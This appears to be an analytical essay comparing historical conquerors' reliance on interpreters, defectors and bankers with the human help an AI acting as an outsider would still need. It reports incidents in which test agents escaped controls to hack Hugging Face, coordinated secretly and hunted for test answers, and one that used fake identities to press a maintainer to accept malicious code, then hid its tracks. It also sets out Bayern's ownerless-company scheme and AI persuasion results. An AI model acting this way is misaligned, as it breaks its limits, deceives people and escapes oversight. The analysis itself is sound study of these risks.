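The expedition was already failing when Ortiz died, so his death did not ruin it. De Soto had lost about 250 men and 150 horses while Ortiz was alive. When he broke camp in March 1542, he had 300 fighting men and 40 horses, some of them lame, and was heading into snow and flooded country. De Soto died of a fever in May. Local guides who wanted to be rid of the army may also have caused some of the detours, and even Ortiz might not have prevented those.

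The months before Ortiz's death are better evidence that de Soto needed interpreters in general. In the province of Tula, nobody with him could understand the people. He cut off the right hands and noses of six prisoners and sent them to the chief, explaining by signs that the chief had three days to submit. A man then came weeping into the camp and made a speech that no one understood. De Soto sent him back for an interpreter, and within a few days the chief supplied a man who knew the language of Cayas, the province the Spaniards had just left. The army was delighted, because it could not travel without an interpreter. Even with Ortiz alive, de Soto relied on a chain of interpreters and needed new local ones as he moved.

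### Möngke's war without the later fleet

Möngke, Khubilai's elder brother and predecessor as Great Khan, attacked the Song in 1258. From February 1259 he besieged Diaoyucheng, a fortress on a mountain in Sichuan, with more than 100,000 men against perhaps 20,000 or 30,000. He died that August without taking it, and his army withdrew. Khubilai conquered all of the Song within twenty years, with a river fleet that Liu Zheng helped to build. This looks like strong evidence that the Mongols could not win without men who understood river warfare.

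The comparison is much weaker than it looks. Möngke's death began a succession war that no fleet could have prevented. Khubilai led another of the armies in 1259 and crossed the Yangtze without the later fleet, but then went north to claim the throne. When he later concentrated his forces on Xiangyang, whereas Möngke had spread his over several fronts, he also had new siege engines from Persia. Diaoyucheng was also an exceptionally strong fortress, and it surrendered only in 1279, several years after the Mongols had their fleet.

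A better comparison comes from within the siege of Xiangyang, where Aju could not starve the city while Song boats could reach it. This suggests that the Mongols needed someone who could build and crew river vessels, but not necessarily Liu Zheng, since Shi Shu's northern troops were also building junks.

A conqueror can benefit greatly from a defection even if it has no use for the defector's skills. Liu had fought for the Song in 1258–59, so his defection weakened the Song as well as strengthening the Mongols. If he had retired to his estates instead, the Mongols would still have faced one fewer good general, though they would have learned nothing from him.

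### How much can an intermediary demand?

Emerson argued that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it, and that this works in both directions. An intermediary whom the outsider cannot replace should therefore be able to ask for a lot, unless she needs the outsider just as badly.

Suppose an outsider and one intermediary can gain 100 together and nothing apart. Either can end the project by leaving, so each gets 50 if they bargain as equals.

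Suppose a second intermediary can do exactly the same work. One way to divide the gain is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. If the parties join the project one at a time, each party's share is the amount the total gain rises when it joins, averaged over every possible order. Here the project becomes worth 100 once the outsider and either intermediary, A or B, have joined.

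| Order of joining | Outsider adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Outsider, B, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, outsider, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, outsider | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, outsider, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, outsider | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The outsider's share rises from 50 to about 67, and each intermediary gets about 17. With *n* interchangeable intermediaries, the outsider adds the full 100 unless it happens to join first, so its share is 100 × *n*/(*n* + 1). With nine of them it gets 90, and they split the remaining 10.

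The Shapley value is a rule for sharing fairly, and intermediaries can get less than that in real bargaining. If A asks for 17, B can offer to do the work for 16, and A can then offer 15. Competition can drive their share down to zero, or in practice to whatever the work costs them. If they agree to bargain as one, the outsider faces a single party again, and A and B get 25 each. Bankers who could agree on an exchange rate had this advantage over the Company, which may be one reason its officials in Calcutta wanted to reduce the bankers' influence.

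An outsider also gains from having its own method, even a poor one. If it could make 40 of the 100 without any intermediary, it would have to bargain only over the other 60. Splitting that evenly with a single intermediary would give the intermediary 30 and leave the outsider with 70. Bengal's revenue improved the Company's position with its bankers in this way.

These sums hold only if the intermediary is free to leave. Malinche was not free at first, so Cortés could depend on her heavily while giving her very little. Her poor treatment in 1519 is therefore not evidence that he could have managed without her. Omichund, by contrast, had leverage because of the harm he could do rather than his services, which another messenger might have provided.

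Emerson lists four changes that can restore the balance when one side depends too much on the other. The weaker side can want less, as Grijalva did when he settled for barter. It can find alternatives, which is why Grijalva asked about the lost Spaniards. It can give the stronger side more reason to value the relationship, often by granting status, as Khubilai did with the generals who joined him. The stronger side can also lose its own alternatives. When Clive took Chandernagore, he left the discontented courtiers of Bengal with only one European army to turn to, whether or not he saw it that way.

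### Can the outsider check the work?

The less outsiders know of a language, the more they need an interpreter and the harder it is for them to check his work. After a battle at Champotón in 1518, Grijalva gave three prisoners beads and sent them to invite their chief to make peace. None of them came back. The Spaniards thought that their interpreters, Julián and Melchor, might have misrepresented the message, but they couldn't find out. The prisoners also had reason to stay away even if the message was translated correctly, because their side had just lost a battle.

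On Cozumel, Grijalva had a better choice of intermediary, a woman from Jamaica whose canoe had drifted there two years earlier. She spoke the same language as the people of Cuba, which many of his men understood. He sent her to fetch the islanders and kept Julián and Melchor back in case they ran away. She returned without the islanders, but he could question her himself.

Some other kinds of help are easier to check. A paymaster knows within weeks whether a banker's transfer has reached the army, and a badly built junk leaks. By contrast, the Mongols had to besiege Xiangyang for about five years before they knew that Liu Zheng's advice was good. An army can check an interpreter's directions by following them, which took de Soto's army up to three days each time, but it can only be sure about an ambush warning by risking the ambush.

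One remedy is to put the same question to two interpreters separately. Suppose each makes a serious mistake in 10% of messages. In a chain like Aguilar and Malinche's, a mistake by either can distort the message. If the two interpreters instead work separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong only 1% of the time. When they disagree, the outsider knows that something is wrong, though it can't always tell which of them to believe. The method fails if the two have agreed on a story or heard the same rumour.

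Hostages work less well against bad translation than against open revolt, because the outsider can punish only a betrayal it notices. Taking hostages also doesn't help when nobody available has the needed skill. De Soto took the chief of Cayas with him to Tula, but neither the chief nor any of his men could speak to the people there.

A share in the profits gives the intermediary a reason to be honest even when nobody is checking. Suppose the outsider promises an interpreter 20 if it wins. If she thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, the promise is worth 16 to her, and the enemy must offer more than that to win her over. If the chance falls to 30%, the promise is worth only 6. Profit-sharing works worst when the outsider is losing, which is when a betrayal would hurt it most. Melchor had no share to lose when he ran away. The interpreter must also believe that the outsider will pay, and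 anyone who had heard about Omichund's red treaty would have had doubts.

The surest remedy is for the outsider to learn the skill, which can take years, but even a little knowledge helps with checking. If a listener understands one sentence in five, and the interpreter cannot tell which, a ten-sentence lie has about an 11% chance of escaping notice (0.8 to the tenth power). An interpreter who wanted to deceive such a listener would have to be careful.

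Some Spaniards in Mexico did learn local languages. Juan de la Anunciación, a friar from Granada who died in 1594, published sermons in Nahuatl. But colonial governments kept using local interpreters long after the conquest. Gaspar Antonio Chi, a Maya nobleman born about 1531 and taught by the Spanish friar Diego de Landa, spent most of his career translating between Maya and Spanish. By then the Spaniards had schools that could train more people like him, so they still needed interpreters but did not depend on any particular one.

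### How long dependence lasted

In all three conquests, the conquerors stopped needing a particular person well before they stopped needing someone in that role. The durations below are rough estimates, and Malinche's is the least certain.

| Role | What the intermediary supplied | Available substitutes | How long dependence lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter (Malinche) | Translation from Nahuatl, first into Maya and later into Spanish | Signs, for barter only; Francisco, once he had learned Spanish; other speakers of Nahuatl and Maya, if Cortés could find them | On Malinche, probably some months to two years; on interpreters, for decades after 1521 |
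| Defector (Liu Zheng and Lü Wenhuan) | Skill in river warfare, knowledge of Song defences, influence over Song commanders | Other northern officers for boats; Persian engineers for sieges; no obvious substitute for Lü's family ties | On Liu, a few years at most; on Lü, until the Song court surrendered in 1276; on Chinese sailors, until the last naval battle in 1279 |
| Financier (the Jagat Seths and later banking houses) | Loans, transfers of money, contacts at the nawab's court | Rival houses and Parsi contractors; silver under armed guard; Bengal's taxes from 1765 | On the Seths, until about 1765; on bankers as a group, until at least 1807 |

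## Language and inside knowledge: what an AI could obtain without human help

Cortés needed Malinche because he spoke no Nahuatl and could not wait to learn it. The Mongols needed Liu Zheng and Lü Wenhuan partly because they knew the Song from the inside. Anyone who expects an AI outsider to manage without local people has to assume that it needs neither an interpreter nor an informant. The evidence that an AI could do without an interpreter is much stronger than the evidence that it could do without an informant.

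### Why a language model starts with the language

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of human writing. To predict how a Spanish business letter will end, it has to learn Spanish grammar and vocabulary, and how people in business address one another. The collection includes many languages, and some texts appear in several of them, so the model also learns which expressions correspond. Cortés had no comparable knowledge of the local languages when he landed in Mexico.

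People still supplied the language, but they did so in advance, by writing the text that trained the model, and few of them expected that use. An interpreter who dislikes his employer can run away, as Melchor did, but these writers can't withdraw their help because the model has already learned from their text.

An AI outsider would also not need a chain of interpreters, since one model can translate directly between any two languages it knows well. It would not have to wonder, as Grijalva did about Julián and Melchor, whether an interpreter had changed the message on purpose. It could still make mistakes, and checking with a second copy of the same model would be a poor way to catch them, because both copies would tend to make the same ones.

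### Large languages and small ones

The Conference on Machine Translation compares translation systems every year on new texts. For the 2025 round, the organisers looked for difficult material (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Human judges, mostly professional translators, marked the errors in each translation and, for most languages, scored it from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs they judged, and in 10 of those it equalled or beat the human translation. The human translations were also by professionals, but may not have been edited to the standard a publisher or a court would expect.

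The results varied widely by language. Gemini scored 94.9 for translations into Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, and the human translator scored 92.6. In Icelandic, the human scored 87.5 and Gemini 77.6. In Maasai, an East African language, Gemini scored 9.8 and the human 9.6, but the judges hardly agreed with one another, so these scores are weak evidence of either translator's ability. Recorded speech was the hardest material, probably because the automatic transcripts contained mistakes.

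In 2026 two research groups tested smaller languages by having models translate English texts into another language and back again. A judge then compares the original with the English that comes back, so nobody needs to know the other language. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) used this method in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*. They found that leading open-source models scored above 88 out of 100 in languages with plenty of digital text and below 50 in languages with little. A score under 80 means a person should check the translation. In the languages with little digital text, the best model they tested scored 75.4 and the next best 43.7.

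*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models in 30 languages and found that translation quality closely followed each language's share of text on the web. English makes up about 41% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, while Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, make up about 0.0001% each. But the gap is closing, and the average score for the languages with the least text has risen from 0.33 to 0.51 out of 1 as companies have released new models. The best models now score about 0.74 in these languages, compared with about 0.85 in the largest ones.

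Burkert and his co-authors, who work for a translation company, also asked the models to spot grammatical errors. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and when models failed, they usually accepted an ungrammatical sentence. The test exaggerates the weakness, because linguists chose the sentences that current models found hardest. Still, an AI could get its meaning across while making mistakes that a native speaker would notice, which would matter if it wanted to pass for a local.

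Models can often read a small language that they cannot write. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna et al., 2026) describes a system built at Meta to reduce this problem. By the paper's count, the system raised the number of languages that models understand "sufficiently well" from about 200 to over 400, out of the world's roughly 7,000. Part of the new training text came from human translators, who worked in more than a hundred languages with very little written material. For those languages, the developers still needed human translators, but only while building the system.

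Some evidence is more favourable to small languages. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) compared translations of medical texts in eight languages and found that models kept the meaning about equally well whether a language had much digital text or little. But it relied on automatic scores for similarity of meaning, which may hardly change when a translation drops the word "not".

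Round-trip translation tests also can't show how a listener would understand the translation. An interpreter could have put Moctezuma's offer of his "seat of authority" into Spanish and back into Nahuatl without losing a word, and Cortés could still have mistaken a courtesy for a surrender. More than half of the passages that Skorobogat and colleagues use test implied meaning, politeness and similar features, but the judge compares only the original English with the English that comes back.

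The best reason to think an AI might need an interpreter is that some languages have little writing, but this applies to few of the people an AI outsider would most need to deal with. Ministries, banks and armies mostly work in languages with plenty of text, so in a capital city an interpreter would be a convenience at most. Many speakers of small languages also speak a larger one, though an interpreter could still be indispensable in a valley where people speak only an unwritten language.

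### Persuading strangers

Malinche negotiated as well as translated, and an AI outsider would also have to get people to do things. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI persuaders with skilled human ones in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

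In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a proposal about British policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a human or an AI, without knowing which, and rated it again. Half of these conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win £1,000. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the ten proposals themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time. Later, 43 of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

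| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from the amount of information it provided. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, but false claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

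In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

An AI may not need private information about the people it wants to persuade, though the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments. One group of researchers found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were clearly more persuasive, while another found that tailoring added little.

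These results are a long way from showing that an AI could win over someone like Lü Wenhuan, who held out for years with his life and his city at stake. Participants in the experiments had at most £1 to lose, and nobody would punish them for changing their minds. They were also talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that an AI might not beat a persuader people already know and trust.

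The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A conspirator would have to keep cooperating for months while the danger grew and his friends tried to talk him out of it.

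An AI outsider might not always need that kind of commitment. A clerk who approves one payment does not have to remain convinced the following week. An AI could also talk to the same person every day, though it is unknown whether repeated conversations would preserve or strengthen the effect. The experiments are good evidence that an AI can obtain small favours from strangers by text, but weak evidence that it could keep a follower who had something to lose.

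### Four kinds of inside knowledge

A member of a society can give an outsider several kinds of inside knowledge, and an AI could get some kinds much more easily than others.

| Kind | Example from the Mongol war against the Song | Could computer intrusion supply something similar today? |
|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge | Xiangyang stood on the Han River and had strong walls | Unnecessary, because anyone can read it |
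| Secret records | Where the Song had placed their troops | Yes, if the records are on a computer that the intruder can reach |
| Tacit know-how | How Song generals would react to a siege | Partly, from traces in messages and files |
| Trusted position | Lü Wenhuan's influence over his relatives and old comrades | No, though an impostor might borrow it for a while |

A language model learns a great deal of published knowledge along with the language, and it can look up much of the rest. Secret records are harder to get, but organizations now keep many of them on computers, where an intruder may be able to copy in an afternoon what would once have taken a disloyal clerk months to copy by hand.

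But records can be wrong. The German officials' list of chiefs in Cameroon contained mistakes, so anyone who stole it could have been misled about who was chief, while a villager could have pointed out the real one. An informant who knows which records are wrong may therefore be useful even to an outsider who has all of them.

Tacit know-how is what people can do or sense without having written it down, such as a native speaker's feel for grammar. Language models have acquired much of that feel from text, so an AI could in principle acquire know-how of this kind. But most skills leave far fewer written traces than language does. The engineers at an old power station may know which gauge sticks in cold weather and may never have mentioned it in writing. An AI could also learn by trial and error, as the Mongols' new river crews presumably did, if its mistakes were not too damaging.

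A trusted position depends on other people being willing to act on the holder's word. Lü Wenhuan could have written down everything he knew about the Yangtze defences, but the document would not have persuaded his cousin to surrender.

### Access without an insider

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that can take many steps on a computer by itself.) According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on several of its models, with reduced safeguards, when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They exploited software weaknesses and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, and in this account no human insider let them in.

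Fortune (2026) reported in July that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were searching its datasets for answers that would let them pass a test. METR, a research organization that investigated the incident at OpenAI's request, concluded in August that they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. On either account, they were looking for information that nobody had meant to give them, which an outsider might otherwise get from an informant. The agents also helped one another, coordinating the attack on a secret message board (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

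The incident is strong evidence that an AI can sometimes reach private systems without an accomplice inside, but weaker evidence that it can reach well-guarded ones. OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the weeks before, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) maintains that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the attack. That is plausible, but OpenAI has an interest in believing it. The agents were working on a test, and nothing in these accounts suggests they were trying to gain control over people.

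An intruder can also lose access quickly. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that Hugging Face had already cancelled the login credentials involved when OpenAI asked it to. The intruder keeps whatever it has copied, but that information goes out of date. A defector who still has friends on the other side may keep hearing news, and he can answer questions that the files don't cover.

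### The maintainer who refused

Later the same month, an AI agent tried to get a person to use his position on its behalf. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a routine test in which models had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the open internet that AISI had not authorized. Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took 17 of them.

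In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, and maintainers decide which changes to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several people and used these fake identities to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

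People trusted the maintainer enough to run code because he had approved it. The agent could not take his position, so it tried to use his authority by surrounding him with people who seemed to agree. This failed at least partly because a human reviewer looked at the code itself.

One refusal does not show that such attempts usually fail. AISI thought that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being alert. Suppose only one maintainer in a hundred would give in to this kind of pressure. An AI that approached 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) if their decisions were independent. They probably would not be, because maintainers warn one another and the companies that host their projects remove suspicious accounts. After this incident, AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what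 the agent had left behind.

Contacting many people helps only when any one of them could provide what is needed. The Mongols could have written to a hundred Song officers and hoped that one would desert, but only a few men could bring the Lü family over to the Mongol side. An AI that needed a particular general or central banker could not improve its chances by writing to a hundred other people.

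AISI had given the agent internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI does not yet know how far the agent thought it was dealing with real people. These conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often agents would behave this way, but they matter less to whether a person in a trusted position can stop one.

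The main objection to the claim that an AI needs no informant is that nobody can steal trust the way they can steal a file. An intruder can take over a trusted person's account and write in his name, and sometimes that will be enough, as Admiral Watson's forged signature was to deceive Omichund. But a commander who receives a message telling him to surrender his city will probably want to speak to the sender. The Hugging Face incident makes it fairly likely that an AI could do without the informant who copies documents, at least where security is poor. Neither incident is evidence that it could do without a Lü Wenhuan, whose colleagues had known him for years and could see for themselves how Khubilai had treated him.

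## Money, legal standing and physical work: where an AI still needs people

An AI that could copy every file in a city would still have to pay for things, enter into contracts and have objects moved. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, had to deal with all three at its shop in San Francisco. According to Blooloop, a trade news site, the company signed a three-year lease and left almost everything else to an agent named Luna. Luna chose the products, prices and opening hours. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire.

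Luna, an AI agent running a retail store, hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that their legal employer is Andon Labs. Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, but PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* points out that the law required a human notary. Luna could manage a budget, but a company had to hold the lease and employ the staff, and people had to do the physical work.

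### Controlling money

Anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it without a bank's approval, and software can use a key as easily as a person can. For everyday purchases, an agent would probably use a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks, notes that stablecoin payments work around the clock and cost fractions of a cent.

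Agents can also spend ordinary money. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Building the Agentic Economy*, Mastercard's "Agentic Tokens" record which agent acted and let it pay within set limits. The law firm Freshfields (2026) describes some payment systems in which nobody meaningfully reviews a purchase at the time, and others in which the customer must confirm it. Europe's new digital identity wallet, which financial institutions must accept by November 2027, is designed on the assumption that a person will approve each transaction.

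In 2026, an agent can spend a person's money without asking each time, but a person usually had to open the account. Persona says that a business issuing a card and crypto wallet for an agent will probably have to verify the identity of the user behind it. Persona profits from such checks, but banks had to verify their customers' identities long before AI agents existed. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* reports that the International Monetary Fund wants regulators to go further and require financial bots to have verifiable identities linked to legal entities. This is a proposal, so it does not limit agents today.

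An AI could hold cryptocurrency without passing these checks, because software can create a wallet without any company verifying who controls it. The AI would face the checks later, when it wanted to change a large sum into dollars or buy from a seller who accepts only bank transfers.

Earning money can also require a person. The Trends.vc podcast *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced* describes a man who registered his agent on seven online task boards in one night. On one of them, Superteam Earn, an agent can win a reward but only a human can claim it. He had received nothing when he wrote about it, but this is one man's experience, and some payments were still pending. An AI outsider might avoid the task boards' rules by stealing money instead of earning it.

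### Owning property and making contracts

An AI can spend money but cannot legally own it. The law recognizes only human beings and organizations such as companies as *legal persons*, which can own property, make contracts and sue. If a supplier cheated the San Francisco shop, Andon Labs could sue him, but Luna could not.

According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), no legally recognized framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent unless the agent's acts count as those of a legal person, in which case the ordinary law of agency would apply. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, lawyers at another firm, add in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that financial and consumer protection laws assume a human decided to make the payment.

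When an AI agent causes harm, courts look for a person or company behind it. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. PayRam's *What Is Know Your Agent* concludes that the law treats the user as having authorized the agent's mistakes. That overstates the law, because removing one defence does not prove that the user was at fault.

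An AI outsider might not care whether it legally owned anything, but many of the people it dealt with would. A landlord wants a tenant he can sue, and an electricity company wants to know who will pay the bill, so the AI would need somebody else's name on the contract. That person would legally own whatever he held for the AI and could keep it, which would give him leverage. The AI could not sue him, just as Omichund could not enforce the red treaty, though it might threaten him or stop paying him.

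### Bayern's company without members

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described how software might get the use of a company without becoming a legal person itself. His idea relies on the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, called members, have great freedom to decide how it is run. It works in four steps:

1. A person sets up an LLC with himself as the only member.
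2. He writes an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, under which the company must do whatever a particular program decides.
3. He transfers property to the company.
4. He resigns, and nobody replaces him.

If this works, the company is still a legal person that can own property, sign a lease and sue, and it no longer has a member who could overrule the program. The obvious difficulty is that, under the model statute that a number of states have based their laws on, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can set aside.

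The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that Bayern reads single provisions in isolation, although the statutes as a whole are written for companies with people behind them. A judge could follow the evident purpose of the law and refuse to recognize an ownerless company. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, however, accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could control a company in this way, and feared that criminals would be the first to benefit. He also thought that governments would struggle to stop such companies, because American states often do not know who controls the companies they register and a company can easily move to a state with looser rules.

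Scherer is probably right that a court would be reluctant to leave property under a program's control. But somebody would have to bring the case, and LoPucki argues that nobody may notice. Banks are a more immediate obstacle, because they ask who controls a company before they open an account. The scheme also needs a willing human founder. The AI would depend on him only briefly, since he could leave after the fourth step, but until then he could refuse or quietly add terms that would let him return.

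Some states have since ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognize it, and applies the same ban to plants, animals, bodies of water and the weather. These laws stop a program from becoming a legal person itself, but do not obviously stop Bayern's scheme, in which the company is the legal person.

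Other scholars would give AI agents a limited legal status so that somebody can be held to account. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses a proposal for an "A-corp", which would group all of one user's agents into a single entity that could make contracts and pay fines. Unlike Bayern's company, an A-corp would always have a human owner. Krook opposes making AI agents criminally responsible because he sees no good way to punish them. If a court banned one copy of a model, the user could start another, and banning the whole model would also punish copies that had done nothing wrong.

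### RentAHuman

An agent with money but no body can pay people to act for it. On RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 for this purpose, people list their skills and location, and agents or human customers post tasks. According to the site's page *Hire humans for any task*, the site holds the customer's payment in escrow until the customer approves proof of the work.

The early tasks included counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* mentions an offer of $100 to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and suggests that the whole site may be a gimmick. But Semafor reports that one agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. An agent would need a person for an ordinary physical errand like that.

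Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 task listings publicly visible on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of around a million dollars. More than a third of listings paid less than $10. Over 90% allowed remote work, so the site offered little physical work tied to a particular place.

Of the 303 listings, 204 came through the ordinary website and 99 through "programmatic" channels, which let software post tasks without anyone filling in a form. The programmatic listings may not have come from autonomous AIs, since a person can write a short program that posts twenty tasks or tell an AI assistant exactly what to post. They also came from only 28 account identifiers, so a few enthusiasts could have posted many of them.

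Mehta and Deshkumar found signs of automation, such as one account that posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. They call their figure of 32.7% a lower bound because software can also operate the ordinary website. That is true for posts made through software, but the share that an AI decided to make without human direction could be much smaller.

The paper gives contradictory figures for how many jobs found workers. It states that 295 of the 303 listings, or 97.4%, were filled or partly filled, but its own breakdown shows 168 listings still open and 50 cancelled. The 295 seems to be a count of individual places filled, since a single listing can ask for hundreds of workers. The listings offered 12,049 places in all, so the fill rate would be 2.4%, though another table in the paper gives 0.8%. The site's records are also unreliable, because 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed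 show no places filled. The safest conclusion is that recorded hiring was rare.

The site claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and the paper reports a median of 29 applications per listing. Workers this easy to replace have little bargaining power. They also couldn't be sure who was hiring them, because the site labelled the poster as human on 300 of 303 listings, including every one posted through a programmatic channel.

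Mehta and Deshkumar also looked for abuse, including fraud and impersonation. They sorted 35 cases into six categories, but their test of simple filters refers to 51 abusive listings, so the share of abusive listings was between about 12% and 17%. The median price of $25 was for all listings, though the abstract gives the impression that it was the typical price of abuse.

Some of the cases look harmless. One listing that the researchers marked as security-relevant asked for a delivery to a man in Barcelona at an exact time, and they saw no sign that a person had reviewed it. Krook quotes what is evidently the same listing. It begins "My human David" and asks somebody to bring David a cold Pepsi, and David may have known about the request.

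### What happened when reporters tried it

Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, offered himself for hire on RentAHuman and earned nothing in two days. Wilkins recounts in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* that Rogers first asked for $20 an hour and then $5, but no agent contacted him. He also applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, and heard nothing back.

An agent then accepted him almost at once for a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic. Rogers realized it was a publicity stunt for another startup and stopped replying. The agent sent him ten messages within a day and wrote to his work email. His last job was putting up flyers for 50 cents each. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, he took a taxi to collect them, but the meeting point changed while he was on the way, and the flyers were not ready when he arrived.

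Wilkins concludes that an AI acting as an employer is still a fantasy. Two days on a new website are too little evidence for that, and Luna did hire staff. But the flower job does show how little an agent can do when a worker loses interest. He had no reason to fear the agent, which could send more messages but not visit him in person.

A later case shows how much human help an AI employer may have. In March 2026 an agent called Lobsty Klawfman hired a man in Mexico through RentAHuman to release a lobster into the sea. In *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?*, Wilkins reports that the agent's anonymous human operators credited it with the idea and the choice of worker. But the agent could not see videos, so the operators had to tell it that the man had failed to film the moment of release before it could scold him. The agent announced that it had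 paid $270, but the man complained that he had not received it. An employer that cannot inspect the work needs somebody to check it, just as Grijalva needed somebody to check Julián and Melchor.

### Helpers who do not know the purpose

Krook worries that an AI could divide a crime into tasks that each look harmless, so that none of the people it hired would know they were helping to commit it. English law calls such a person an *innocent agent*. In the old case of Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife, because she did not know about the poison.

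The rule works well when whoever gives the orders is human. But current law treats an AI as property and cannot convict it. If an agent went beyond anything its user had asked for, and the workers knew nothing, there might be nobody to convict. Krook calls this a "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

Krook measures the gap by asking whether the user, the AI, the developer and the hired worker would be liable in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 answers, he counts one clear yes, ten that depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. This count overstates the gap, because five of the answers concern the AI, which cannot be liable in any scenario, and a crime can still be punished if one of the other three is guilty. The gap exists mainly where the AI acted against its user's wishes or where nobody can find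 the user.

Krook would narrow it by making users and workers liable for dangers that are common knowledge. He also expects courts to demand reasonable care from people who take orders from an AI, for example when it asks them to accept a very large transfer of money. Workers who risk nothing by staying ignorant have little reason to ask what a job is for. Such a duty might lead them to ask, or to turn the job down, because they could go to prison.

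An unwitting worker has much less power over an outsider than a banker or general who knows whom he is serving.

| | Hired worker who does not know the purpose | Banker or general who knows whom he serves |
|---|---|---|
| What he can refuse | One task, which another applicant can usually take over | A loan or a surrender that few other people could supply |
| What he can reveal | His instructions, messages and payments | The aim, the plan and the names of others involved |
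| What he can demand | About the going rate | High office, protection or a share of the gains |

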